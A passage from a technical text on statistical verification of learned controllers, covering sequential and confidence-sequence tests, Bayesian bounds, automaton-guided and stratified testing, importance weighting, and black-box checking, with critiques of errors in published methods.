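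Reversing the hypotheses would make a shortage of data favour the controller. If the null hypothesis is "safe" ($p \le 0.01$) and the test runs for 20 episodes, one crash isn't enough to reject it at the 5 per cent level, because a controller with $p = 0.01$ would crash at least once in 18 per cent of such tests. Rejection takes two crashes. A controller that crashes in one episode out of 20 on average would then pass 74 per cent of the time, and more often with fewer episodes. With "unsafe" as the null hypothesis, a test that is too short can only fail to approve the controller. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes the null hypothesis as the sceptic's view.

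Any valid confidence interval can serve as a test of whether the failure probability is below a limit. Budde and colleagues suggest answering "yes" if the whole interval lies below the limit, "no" if it lies above, and "unknown" otherwise. The "unknown" answer matters in practice because a controller whose failure probability is near the limit will often need more data than the tester planned for.

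### Testing one episode at a time

A fixed-sample test runs every planned episode, even when the result is clear early. If the lander crashes in four of its first ten episodes, the other 289 are unnecessary. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. Younes and Simmons used this test in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, one of the founding papers of statistical model checking.

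Wald's test compares two particular failure probabilities, for example 0.01 and 0.02. After each episode the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the lower rate explains the results so far. After $m$ episodes with $k$ failures it is

$$R_m=\left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^{m-k}\left(\frac{0.01}{0.02}\right)^{k}.$$

The ratio $R_m$ starts at 1. Each episode without a crash raises it by about 1 per cent, and each crash halves it. Let $\alpha$ be the tolerated chance of accepting the lower rate when the higher one is true, and $\beta$ the tolerated chance of the opposite error. The tester accepts the lower rate when $R_m$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and the higher rate when it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 5 per cent, these thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

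If the lander never crashes, the ratio passes 19 after 291 episodes, since $\ln 19/\ln(0.99/0.98)$ is just over 290. If it crashes in episode 100, the ratio drops from 2.73 to 1.37, and without further crashes the tester accepts the lower rate after episode 360. Each crash therefore delays acceptance of the lower rate by about 69 episodes. The tester accepts the higher rate if the lander crashes five times within the first 56 episodes.

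By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 850 episodes on average if the true rate is 0.01 and about 680 if it is 0.02. A fixed-sample test with the same two error probabilities takes about 1,570. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error probabilities this small takes fewer episodes on average at either rate.

The rates between 0.01 and 0.02 form the indifference region, where the error limits don't apply and the tester agrees in advance to accept either answer. Accepting "the lower rate" therefore supports the claim that $p<0.02$, with the 5 per cent error limit, but not that $p$ is at most 0.01, because a controller with $p=0.015$ will often get the same verdict. The zero-failure formula supports the claim that $p<0.02$ after 149 episodes, about half of Wald's 291, but it gives no rule for continuing after a crash.

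A sequential test also needs new episodes. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* explains how a tester can draw conclusions from old recordings alone, but the tester can fully control the probability of error only by generating runs on demand.

### Stopping when the results look good

Unlike the thresholds of a fixed-sample test, Wald's thresholds account for repeated looks at the data. Suppose a tester wants to show $p<0.01$ and plans 299 episodes, but the controller crashes in one of them. The tester extends the run to 473 episodes, the number that allows one failure. A second crash raises the target to 628, and a third raises it to 773. Each of these four tests is valid on its own at 95 per cent confidence. But a controller with $p$ exactly 0.01 has about an 11 per cent chance of passing at least one of them, more than double the stated 5 per cent error.

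Restarting the count after every crash is worse, because a tester who waits for 299 crash-free episodes in a row will eventually approve any controller that can land at all. Those 299 episodes will look exactly like a successful test. Approval takes about 1,900 episodes on average at a failure probability of 0.01, and about 21,000 at 0.02.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after every episode is invalid, however much data is collected. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average differs from the true value by more than any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$ infinitely often. The width of an ordinary confidence interval also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so someone who computes a new 95 per cent interval after every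 episode will, with probability one, eventually get an interval that excludes the true value. The paper found this mistake in the correctness proofs of six out of seven earlier methods for analysing MDPs by repeated sampling. Budde and colleagues report a similar problem in software, where only two of ten tools used a valid method by default when the user specifies a precision and the tool determines how long to sample.

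One fix is to divide the permitted error among the looks. With four planned looks, each can have an error of 1.25 per cent, which raises the first target from 299 to 437 crash-free episodes. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals this way, with a stricter error limit at each stage. Dividing the error equally is simple but requires more episodes than necessary, because the looks share most of their data and their errors therefore tend to occur together.

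The likelihood ratio avoids the waste, for a reason that takes only a line of arithmetic. Suppose that the true failure probability is 0.02. The ratio is multiplied by $0.99/0.98$ with probability 0.98 and by $0.5$ with probability 0.02, so the average factor is

$$0.98\times\frac{0.99}{0.98}+0.02\times 0.5=1.$$

If the true failure probability is exactly 0.02, the ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one pound and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 pounds, however long the game lasts. If the chance were higher, stopping at 20 pounds would yield more than one pound on average, which is impossible with fair bets. If the true failure probability is above 0.02, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is smaller. A tester who approves the controller only when the ratio reaches 20 can therefore check it after every episode,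 stop at any time, or carry on after a disappointing start, and the chance of approving an unsafe controller is still at most 5 per cent. Using 20 instead of Wald's approximate threshold of 19 raises the number of crash-free episodes needed for approval from 291 to 296.

The zero-failure test is the riskiest version of the same bet, because a single crash sets the likelihood ratio to zero permanently. When the test compares a failure rate of 0 with a rate of 0.02, each crash-free episode multiplies the ratio by $1/0.98$, so the ratio reaches 20 after 149 episodes without a crash.

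A confidence sequence extends the idea from a single limit to an interval. It consists of an interval $C_n$ for every $n$, constructed so that

$$\Pr(\text{there is some } n \text{ with } p \notin C_n) \le \delta.$$

An ordinary 95 per cent interval is reliable at one sample size chosen beforehand, but a confidence sequence is reliable at all sample sizes simultaneously. A tester can build one by running a betting test against every possible value of $p$ and keeping the values not yet rejected. The resulting intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but by much less than if the tester crudely divided the allowed error among the sample sizes. The tool that Kueffner and colleagues built around confidence sequences needed, on average, one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

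Researchers have begun using these methods in robotics, where each trial may take minutes of a person's time. Snyder and colleagues use a betting test to compare two robot controllers and report up to 70 per cent fewer trials than with fixed-sample tests. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several controllers sequentially. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) uses confidence sequences to track an average that a team of robots re-estimates as data arrive. The CORE-RL tests instead fix the number of episodes in advance, which is equally valid if the tester keeps to that number.

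### Three neural controllers

*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) applied statistical model checking to three simulated systems with neural controllers. The first was an underpowered car that had to climb out of a valley. The second was a two-legged robot whose controller had layers of 400 neurons, too large for the verification tools of the time. The third was a magnet that the controller held in the air above an electromagnet. The requirements were formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how a quantity changes over time, such as "the car reaches the top within 10 seconds".

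For each requirement, they tested whether the probability that a random episode satisfies it is above or below a given threshold. Their algorithm draws a batch of episodes, answers "above" or "below" according to the share that satisfied the requirement, and uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to compute how likely this answer is to be wrong. If that probability is above the permitted error, the algorithm draws another batch. They ran it 100 times for every combination of requirement, threshold and permitted error. The results below are for a permitted error of 5 per cent. The last column gives the average number of episodes for each threshold in the third column, in the same order.

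| System | Requirement | Probability of meeting it | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Reaches the top within 4 s | below 0.3 | 21 |
| Car | Reaches the top within 7 s | between 0.3 and 0.6 | 53, 21 |
| Car | Reaches the top within 10 s | between 0.6 and 0.9 | 16, 72 |
| Robot | Walks farther than 2.4 in 5 s without falling, tilting or drifting sideways | between 0.88 and 0.98 | 21, 44 |
| Robot | Same, farther than 3.0 | between 0.80 and 0.88 | 100, 70 |
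| Magnet | Accumulated position error stays below 1.05 for 5 s | below 0.5 | 19 |
| Magnet | Same, below 1.10 | between 0.5 and 0.7 | 120, 29 |

These tests used few episodes because their claims are coarse. A few episodes can show that a car usually misses a four-second deadline, but it takes many more to tell whether a probability is just above or just below a threshold. None of these results establishes a failure probability anywhere near as low as 0.001, which would require at least 2,995 episodes even without a failure.

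The published tables also need careful reading. Zarei and colleagues write that the car meets the 10-second requirement with a probability of at least 0.9, but the answers in their table are consistent with one another only if the probability is below 0.9. For the robot, the answers make sense if the listed thresholds are limits on the probability of violating the requirement, and the table above uses that interpretation. Even then, one reported average, 21 episodes, is too low, because showing at 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation is below 0.12 takes at least 24 episodes, even if none of them fails.

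The stopping rule is a more serious problem. The algorithm recomputes a fixed-sample error after every batch and stops when the error is low enough, a practice that invalidates fixed-sample tests. Zarei and colleagues cite a theorem that the answer is correct with at least the chosen confidence whenever the true probability differs from the threshold. This guarantee can't hold in general. Suppose the threshold and the true probability are both exactly 0.5. The algorithm still stops with probability one, and by symmetry it answers "above" and "below" equally often. If the true probability is 0.5001 instead, the two answers must still be almost equally likely, so the chance of a wrong answer is close to one half even when the chosen confidence is 95 per cent.

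The experiments may show a trace of this. In the magnet test with a limit of 1.10 and a threshold of 0.5, the answer differed from the majority in 8 of the 100 repetitions, while the theorem allows about 5. At that rate, eight or more would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time, so the excess is weak evidence by itself. When the permitted error was 1 per cent, the algorithm used 330 episodes on average and all 100 answers agreed.

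Near the threshold, a test must either treat both answers as acceptable, as Wald's does, or keep sampling until the data rule one out, as a test based on a confidence sequence does. Zarei and colleagues count the lack of an indifference region as an advantage of their method over Wald's, but it doesn't remove this tradeoff. The confidence they state doesn't follow from their method, although most of their answers are probably correct because they concern probabilities well away from the thresholds.

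### What 95 per cent confidence means

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the testing procedure. If many testers independently ran 2,995 episodes each and claimed $p<0.001$ whenever no episode failed, at most 5 per cent of the tests on controllers with $p \geq 0.001$ would end in that claim. For any one controller, $p$ is a fixed number and the claim is either true or false. GS and colleagues distinguish the confidence level, which controls the uncertainty from a finite sample, from the limit on failures, which expresses how much risk the user will tolerate.

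The test limits the probability that an unsafe controller passes to 5 per cent, but it does not follow that a controller which has passed is safe with a probability of 95 per cent. Younes and Simmons make this mistake in a formula. They first define $\alpha$ correctly, as the largest permitted probability of accepting the alternative hypothesis if the null hypothesis is true, but later write it as a limit on the probability that the null hypothesis is true if the alternative has been accepted.

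The two can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 controllers are each tested for 2,995 episodes and approved if they never fail. Of these, 100 fail once in 10,000 episodes on average, and 900 fail very slightly more often than the limit of once in 1,000. About 74 of the 100 good controllers pass, as do 45 of the other 900. The test has approved only 5 per cent of the controllers that exceed the limit, as guaranteed, but 45 of its 119 approvals, or 38 per cent, are wrong. If the 900 had failed twice in 1,000 episodes, only about two of them would have passed. The share of wrong approvals depends on the mix of controllers tested, and the test results for a single controller contain no information about that mix.

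### The Bayesian alternative

To state the probability that a particular controller is safe, a tester has to supply a prior, a probability distribution over $p$ that expresses what the tester believed before the tests. The tester then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the test results. In the example of the 1,000 controllers, the prior is 10 per cent for the good kind and 90 per cent for the other, and a controller that passes has a probability of 74/119, or 62 per cent, of being good.

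The usual choice for a continuous prior is a beta distribution, because the calculation stays simple. With a prior $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ and $k$ failures in $n$ episodes, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

$$\mathrm{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k).$$

The uniform prior, which treats all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, is $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$. After $n$ episodes without a failure it leads to

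$$\Pr(p<p_0 \mid \text{no failures})=1-(1-p_0)^{n+1}.$$

This reaches 95 per cent for $p_0=0.001$ at $n=2{,}994$, one episode fewer than the confidence bound requires. The two counts are close because the underlying distributions are similar. Budde and colleagues give the Clopper–Pearson upper bound as a quantile of $\mathrm{Beta}(k+1, n-k)$, and the posterior from a uniform prior is $\mathrm{Beta}(k+1, n-k+1)$.

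But the two statements mean different things, and their numbers no longer agree under a different prior. The uniform prior is pessimistic here, since it gives a failure probability below 0.001 only one chance in 1,000 before testing begins. The Jeffreys prior, $\mathrm{Beta}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, another common choice when little is known in advance, puts more weight near zero, so about 1,920 failure-free episodes are enough to reach 95 per cent. A tester who counts 1,000 failure-free episodes of an earlier version of the controller as evidence could start from $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1001)$ and would need only 1,994 new ones. The formula assumes that the new version resembles the old closely enough to justify this, which may not be true.

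The posterior depends on the results and the prior but not on the tester's reason for stopping, so checking after every episode does not change how to compute it. Repeated checks still make an unsafe controller more likely to pass, as described earlier. With a uniform prior and a limit of 0.01 on the failure probability, the posterior probability that the controller is safe reaches 95 per cent at 298 episodes without a failure, 472 with one, 627 with two and 772 with three. Each of these targets is one episode fewer than its fixed-sample equivalent, and a controller exactly at the limit again has about an 11 per cent chance of meeting at least one of them. An authority that wants to limit how often unsafe controllers pass therefore needs a sequential test or a confidence sequence, even if the manufacturer's engineers prefer to use a prior.

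## Choosing tests with an automaton that may be wrong

The bounds in the previous section hold for episodes drawn from any fixed distribution, even if the controller faces a different one in use. A tester can therefore use a learned automaton to choose the distribution, for example to concentrate on starting positions that look dangerous. If the automaton is wrong, the bound still holds for the distribution from which the tests were drawn, but that distribution may rarely produce the situations in which the controller fails.

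### Why the bound does not depend on the automaton

The argument has four premises:

1. Every counted test runs the real controller in its real environment, or in a simulator that the tester trusts.
2. The tester fixes the automaton, and the rule that uses it to draw tests, before the first counted run.
3. Each counted run is an independent draw from that rule.
4. The tester recognises every failure correctly.

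Call the automaton $A$, and let $p_A$ be the probability that a test drawn with its help ends in a failure. Once $A$ is fixed, the number of failures $K$ in $n$ counted runs has a binomial distribution with failure probability $p_A$. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound $U(K)$ therefore satisfies

$$\Pr\big(p_A \le U(K) \mid A\big) \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{for every automaton } A.$$

The automaton is random, because different recordings would have produced a different one. But the inequality holds for each automaton separately, so it also holds on average over all of them. The argument doesn't assume that the automaton is accurate. A tester who loaded the automaton of a different spacecraft by mistake would still get a valid bound on the failure probability of the resulting tests. The argument also doesn't require the Markov property or a finite number of states. *Probabilistic Verification for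 “Black-Box” Systems* likewise makes very weak assumptions about how the system behaves.

In steered tests of the lander, for example, the test software follows the episode on the automaton while the real craft flies. At each step, it observes the craft's cluster, moves to the matching automaton state and looks up the next action there. If the automaton is inaccurate, there may be no matching state. The software then needs a fallback, such as a random action, which is part of the rule that the tester fixed in advance. Because the automaton serves only as a lookup table, the tests still produce a definite distribution of flights even if some of its entries are wrong.

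Inconclusive flights, which never reach the region of interest, don't invalidate the bound either. Suppose 101 of 400 flights are inconclusive and the other 299 all end in a landing. The tester can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that the controller crashes in fewer than 1 per cent of flights that reach the region the way these did. The number of conclusive flights is random, but given that number, their outcomes are still independent and each flight has the same probability of crashing. A worse automaton leads to more inconclusive flights, and so to a weaker bound from the same total number of flights.

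The guarantee also depends on recognising failures, which is easy to overlook. If a crash detector misses one crash in five, the counts reflect only 80 per cent of the true failure probability, so an upper bound of 0.8 per cent on the probability of a detected crash becomes 1 per cent for all crashes.

### Runs that shaped the automaton

The premise testers are most likely to break is that the rule must be set before the counted runs. They may count the recordings used to learn the automaton as tests, because those recordings are also runs of the real controller.

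Suppose a tester has 10,000 recorded episodes, 100 from each of 100 clusters of starting positions, and the controller crashes with probability 1 per cent from every cluster. By luck, about 37 clusters will contain no crash, since $0.99^{100}$ is 0.37. These clusters look safe in the learned automaton. If the tester cites their 3,700 crash-free episodes as evidence, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.08 per cent on the crash probability, which is actually twelve times higher. In 3,700 fresh episodes from the same clusters, the tester would see about 37 crashes.

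Keeping only the worst-looking tests causes the opposite error. In the same recordings, the cluster with the most crashes will usually have four or five. A tester who treats four crashes in 100 episodes as an ordinary sample gets a 95 per cent lower bound of 1.4 per cent, which wrongly rules out the true value. The developers might then retrain the controller to fix a weakness it doesn't have, and a second test of that cluster would probably suggest that the retraining had worked, even if it had changed nothing.

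Refining the automaton in a loop has a similar effect. Tappler and colleagues stop improving their model when the policies computed from it consistently solve the task. A batch of runs with fewer successes would have kept the loop going, so the high success rate in the last batch is partly a result of the stopping rule. Those runs are useful for learning, but a bound on the final policy's failure probability must be computed from new runs.

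Data splitting avoids the bias without new runs. Before looking at the results, the tester randomly assigns each recorded episode to a learning set or a confirmation set. The tester has to assign whole episodes, because time steps from one flight depend on each other. With 5,000 episodes in each set, about 60 of the 100 clusters will have no crashes in the learning set. The confirmation set contains about 3,000 episodes from those clusters, with about 30 crashes, so the estimate returns to 1 per cent.

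The confirmation set is drawn from the recordings, so if only one episode in 1,000 starts in the region of interest, 5,000 held-out episodes will include only about five that do. The recordings may also come from an earlier version of the controller. Fresh confirmation runs solve both problems, because the tester can use the current controller and start every run in the chosen region or steer it there. If the tester changes the region after seeing the confirmation results, those results become learning data, and the new region needs its own fresh runs.

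### A correct bound for the wrong episodes

Even with fresh runs, the tests may target the wrong region. Suppose the tester uses the automaton to mark 10 per cent of operation as risky, because an earlier version of the controller often crashed there. The current controller never crashes in that region, but it crashes in 1 per cent of episodes elsewhere, because one in ten of those episodes passes through a state with a 10 per cent crash risk.

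The learner has merged that state with a harmless one. In 2,500 recorded episodes, the dangerous state has about 225 visits and the harmless one about 2,025. Their observed crash rates differ by 0.10, but IOALERGIA's test, with its Lunar Lander setting, keeps the states apart only if the difference exceeds 0.15. The merged state has a crash probability of about 1 per cent, which doesn't look alarming.

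The tester runs 1,000 fresh episodes in the marked region, and the controller passes them all. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure probability there is below 0.3 per cent, which is correct because the true value is 0. But the failure probability in use is $0.9 \times 0.01$, or 0.9 per cent, three times the bound. The tests do not cover the other 90 per cent of operation, so they do not rule out failure in every episode there.

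The automaton's error has made the tests less relevant to ordinary operation and an unsafe controller harder to detect. In 1,000 episodes drawn from ordinary operation, the tester would have seen about nine crashes. To make a claim about the controller in use, the tester has to relate the test distribution to the operational distribution. The methods below assume that the tester can sample from the operational distribution or knows its relevant probabilities, which may not hold in practice.

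### Strata with known weights

In stratified testing, the tester divides operation into parts, called strata, and tests each one separately. If the strata have operational shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ and failure probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the failure probability in use is

$$p_{\text{use}} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2.$$

In the example, the tester could run 1,000 episodes in the marked stratum and 1,000 outside it. A typical result is no failures in the first and ten in the second. For 95 per cent confidence in both bounds together, the tester allows each a 2.5 per cent chance of error and gets upper bounds of 0.37 and 1.83 per cent. Weighted by 0.1 and 0.9, they add up to a bound of 1.7 per cent on $p_{\text{use}}$. This bound applies to operation, and the true value of 0.9 per cent lies below it. However, 2,000 episodes drawn directly from operation would typically contain 18 failures and give a bound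 of 1.3 per cent. Stratification gave a looser bound because the tester relied on the automaton and ran half the tests in a region without failures.

If the automaton is right, the estimate becomes more precise. Suppose instead that the controller fails in 10 per cent of episodes in the marked region and never elsewhere, so $p_{\text{use}}$ is 1 per cent. With 1,000 tests in each stratum, the standard error is 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for 2,000 operational tests. But the upper bound is about 1.5 per cent either way, because 1,000 failure-free episodes outside the marked region can't rule out a failure probability of up to 0.37 per cent there, and that stratum has a weight of 90 per cent.

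Stratification also can't shorten a failure-free test. If the controller fails with the same probability $p_0$ in every stratum, the chance of $n$ successes is $(1-p_0)^n$ however the tester distributes the episodes. Ruling out a uniform failure probability of one in 1,000, for example, still takes the full 2,995 episodes given by the zero-failure formula. The tester could use fewer only by knowing in advance that some strata are safer, which an automaton without an accuracy guarantee can't establish.

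The stratified bound remains valid even if the automaton is inaccurate, provided that the weights are right and the tests within each stratum follow the operational distribution. Steering can violate the second condition. In the earlier cluster 12 example, the craft crashed in 24 per cent of cases after arriving from cluster 40, but in 6 per cent after arriving from cluster 7. If the craft arrives from cluster 40 in operation but from cluster 7 in the steered tests, the tests greatly underestimate the risk, even though all of them are in cluster 12. Defining strata by starting conditions is safer. The tester draws many starting conditions from operation, sorts them into strata with the automaton, and runs episodes from as many in each stratum as the plan requires. Sorting needs no test runs, so the tester can estimate the weights from a very large sample.

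### Weighting individual tests

Importance weighting corrects each test separately. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of starting condition $x$ in use, $Q(x)$ its probability in the tests, and $f(x)$ the probability that the controller fails from it. The tester records $Y_i = 1$ if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,Y_i.$$

The average value of each term is

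$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)=\sum_x P(x)f(x)=p_{\text{use}}.$$

If half the tests in the original example are in the marked region, each failure there has a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, and each failure elsewhere has a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. Ten failures outside the marked region in 2,000 tests then give $10 \times 1.8/2{,}000$, which is the correct 0.9 per cent.

The calculation requires $Q(x)$ to be positive wherever the controller can fail in use. A tester who stays inside the marked region violates this condition, and weighting cannot account for failures that the tests could not have found. Very small values of $Q$ are almost as bad. If only 1 per cent of tests are outside the marked region, a failure there has a weight of 90. The estimate is still right on average, but it is almost always far from the true value. In 1,000 such tests, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing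 no failure and estimating $p_{\text{use}}$ as 0, while a single failure raises the estimate to 9 per cent, ten times the true value.

The Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply to the weighted outcomes because they are no longer just 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality can be used instead, but its margin grows with the largest weight. For 2,000 tests with weights up to 1.8, the margin is 4.9 percentage points, so the upper bound is 5.8 per cent. Betting tests for bounded quantities can give a tighter bound.

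If the tester took $P(x)$ from the automaton to compute the weights, the automaton's errors would enter the estimate directly. The tester does not need the automaton's $P(x)$ when tests differ from use only in how actions are chosen. The probability of a flight is the product of its action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same in testing and in use, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving only the action probabilities, which are known.

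These weights are useless for long steered flights. A deterministic controller has only one possible action at each step, so a flight with even one different action has a weight of zero. If the steering overrides the controller at a random 10 per cent of steps, only about one 220-step flight in 12 billion has no override. Importance weighting works better for starting conditions, or for a few random disturbances with known probabilities.

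Weighting the outcomes also lets the tester change $Q$ between runs, as long as each choice depends only on earlier results. This works because each weighted outcome has expected value $p_{\text{use}}$ whatever $Q$ the tester chose. With a sequential betting test, the tester can therefore refine the automaton during the counted runs without biasing the estimate.

### Mixing in ordinary operation

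A simpler safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the tests from ordinary operation and choose the rest with the automaton. With a share of 10 per cent,

$$p_{\text{test}} = 0.1\,p_{\text{use}} + 0.9\,p_{\text{guided}} \ge 0.1\,p_{\text{use}},$$

so the failure probability in use is at most ten times the failure probability of the tests. The tester needs no weights, and the guided tests can come from anywhere, including steered flights through an automaton full of errors.

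To claim that $p_{\text{use}}$ is below 1 per cent, the tester must show that $p_{\text{test}}$ is below 0.1 per cent, which takes 2,995 failure-free tests. About 300 of these come from ordinary operation, almost exactly the number that testing only in ordinary operation would need. The 2,700 guided tests therefore do not improve the bound if they all pass, but they help to find faults. If the controller fails in 10 per cent of episodes in the marked region and never elsewhere, the tester needs on average about 11 tests from the mixture to find the first failure, compared with 100 from ordinary operation.

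Failures in the guided tests weaken the bound considerably. Five failures among the 2,995 tests raise the limit on $p_{\text{use}}$ to 3.5 per cent, even if all five occurred in guided tests. The tester could instead decide in advance to base the bound on the operational tests alone and use the guided tests only to search for faults. Mixing the two kinds of test also improves importance weighting, because $Q(x)$ is then at least $0.1\,P(x)$ and no weight can exceed 10.

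### Searching for the worst case

A tester may want to know how badly a system can fail under the worst conditions, as well as how often it fails in ordinary use. Aichernig and Tappler (2017), in *Probabilistic black-box reachability checking*, developed a method for the worst-case question and extended it in 2019. The method applies to systems that respond to inputs with some randomness. It searches for the strategy most likely to cause a particular event within a set number of steps, where a strategy chooses each input based on what has happened so far. For a learned controller, the inputs could be gusts of wind that the tester chooses during a flight, and the event could be a crash. Their experiments did not involve learned controllers.

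The method first runs the system with random inputs. IOALERGIA learns an MDP from these runs, and the model checker PRISM computes the strategy with the highest probability of reaching the event in that MDP. The tester then applies this strategy to the real system, adds the new runs to the data and learns again. In most of the experiments, each input in the first of these rounds had a 75 per cent chance of being random, and this share fell by a twentieth per round. Later rounds therefore explore less and follow the computed strategy more often. If the real system produces an output that the current model doesn't allow, the method continues with random inputs. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if several successive strategies nearly always choose the same inputs.

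Finally, the tester runs the last strategy on the system without the deliberate random inputs and counts how often the event occurs. Aichernig and Tappler wanted the estimate to be within 0.01 of the true value with 99 per cent confidence, which takes 26,492 runs by Hoeffding's inequality. The strategy is fixed before these new runs begin, so the estimate is valid even if the learned model is inaccurate. Aichernig and Tappler mostly ignored the probabilities that PRISM computed, because the model might be inaccurate.

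They tested the method on five simulated systems whose true models they knew, so they could compute the best possible strategy for each. Two were the grid and the coin-tossing protocol described earlier, and two others were models of real network software with random crashes added. They repeated every experiment 20 times and called a strategy near-optimal if its estimated probability was within 0.01 of the best possible probability.

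| System | States | Runs for learning | Event | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 471 | 100,000 | Rarest prize | Near-optimal strategies found; random inputs succeed in 1–2% of runs |
| MQTT message broker | 63 | 6,000 | Crash | All 20 strategies better than random inputs |
| TCP server | 157 | 30,000 | Crash | Near-optimal strategies found; random inputs succeed in under 1% of runs |
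| Grid | 35 | 75,000 | Goal in under 10 steps | Near-optimal strategies found; random inputs practically never succeed |
| Coin-tossing protocol | 272 | 25,000 | Both processes finish | Three quarters near-optimal for under 14 steps, over a quarter for under 20 |

Repeated learning was usually better than learning once from the same number of random runs, because random inputs seldom reached the relevant parts of the larger systems. For the TCP server, repeated learning increased the computing time for learning and model checking from 25 to 729 seconds. But if each step on a real system took 10 milliseconds, the 1.7 million test steps would take 4.7 hours with either approach.

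The experiments also support the decision to ignore PRISM's probabilities. For the message broker, one learned model gave 0.724 as the maximum probability of a crash in fewer than 11 steps, but no strategy on the real system could have exceeded 0.651. An estimate from runs of the system can exceed the true maximum only by sampling error.

### Why the search cannot prove safety

Let $p_s$ be the probability of a crash under strategy $s$, let $\hat s$ be the strategy that the search found, and let $\hat p$ be its estimated crash probability. With at least 99 per cent confidence,

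$$\max_s p_s \;\ge\; p_{\hat s} \;\ge\; \hat p-0.01.$$

The first inequality holds because the maximum over all strategies is at least as high as the value for any one of them, so the result is a lower bound on the worst case. For example, a requirement that no strategy may cause a crash with a probability above 10 per cent is violated if the search finds a strategy with an estimated crash probability of 30 per cent. An estimate of 1 per cent doesn't show that the requirement holds, because the search may have missed a more dangerous strategy.

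The estimate also does not give an upper bound on $p_{\text{use}}$, the failure probability in ordinary use. Ordinary use is one possible strategy, in which inputs are chosen at random, so $p_{\text{use}}$ cannot exceed the true worst-case failure probability. But the search gives only a lower bound on that worst case, and $p_{\text{use}}$ can be above or below this bound.

The coin-tossing protocol shows how far off a search can be. When Aichernig and Tappler learned the model only once, from random runs, three of the 20 resulting strategies never made the protocol finish in fewer than 14 steps, while more than a quarter were near-optimal. Finishing takes at least 12 steps, so the random runs contained little information about the part of the system that mattered. If the event had been a crash, a tester using one of those three strategies would have seen no crash in 26,492 runs. The tester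 could have correctly claimed that the crash probability under that strategy was below 0.012 per cent, but the claim would have been very misleading about the system.

Because results vary, Aichernig and Tappler suggest computing several strategies and discarding those that perform poorly. This is sensible for the search but again introduces selection bias, since the highest of 20 estimates is likely to be too high. The tester can either evaluate the chosen strategy again on fresh runs or divide the permitted error among the 20 estimates, which raises the number of runs for each from 26,492 to about 41,500.

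Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, replace IOALERGIA with the version of L∗ for MDPs. They argue that Aichernig and Tappler's search often settles on an inferior strategy because it mostly samples what already looks best, whereas L∗ samples to identify the transitions from every state. In experiments, their method tended to find better strategies, especially when the system's outputs revealed little about its state.

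Their method also tests the null hypothesis that the crash probability in the model equals the observed frequency on the system. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the method looks for a run that exposes the difference and uses it to improve the model. This works well for finding errors but, as with a null hypothesis of "safe", a shortage of data makes the test less likely to reject the model. Shijubo and colleagues suggest that, because the method converges, one can regard the system as working well if the reported probability of an error is still small after a sufficiently long time. However, convergence in the limit doesn't show when the model has become close to the truth.

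### When a counterexample is enough

The difference between finding a failure and ruling one out is even clearer for deterministic systems. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced black-box checking in 1999, which Leucker's *Learning meets Verification* describes as black-box testing through learning and ordinary model checking. L∗ or a similar algorithm learns a hypothesis, and a model checker searches it for an input sequence that violates the requirement. If there is one, the tester runs it on the real system. If the system also violates the requirement, the fault is real. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and the learner uses it to improve the model.

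A fault confirmed by running the system is real even if the learned automaton is inaccurate. If the model checker finds no violation, an equivalence check compares the automaton with the system. If that check finds no difference either, the procedure ends without finding a fault, and this result is only as reliable as the check. In a random environment, a confirmed failure shows that the controller can fail from some situation, but estimating how often it does so requires repeated new runs.

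FalCAuN, a toolkit for black-box checking of physical systems under software control, reflects this asymmetry. According to Waga's *FalCAuN*, it reports either that the system violates the requirement or that it "likely" satisfies it. For a finite deterministic system, the second result carries a guarantee only if the tester knows the number of states or uses a PAC check, and both have the limits described earlier.

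Waga calls the equivalence check the difficult part, because random tests rarely reach the corner cases that matter. FalCAuN therefore uses robustness, which measures how far a run is from violating the requirement and is negative if the run violates it. For a lander that must touch down at no more than 2 metres per second, a touchdown at 1.5 has a robustness of 0.5. Once the model checker has verified the hypothesis, every run of the hypothesis has positive robustness. Any run of the real system with negative robustness is therefore both a fault and proof that the hypothesis is wrong, so the search favours inputs that bring the real system close to violating the requirement.

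FalCAuN also checks the hypothesis against stricter versions of the requirement. If the lander has to land within 200 steps, the model checker might look for runs that take more than 100. Trying these runs on the system often exposes errors in the relevant part of the hypothesis, and model checking is typically faster than equivalence testing.

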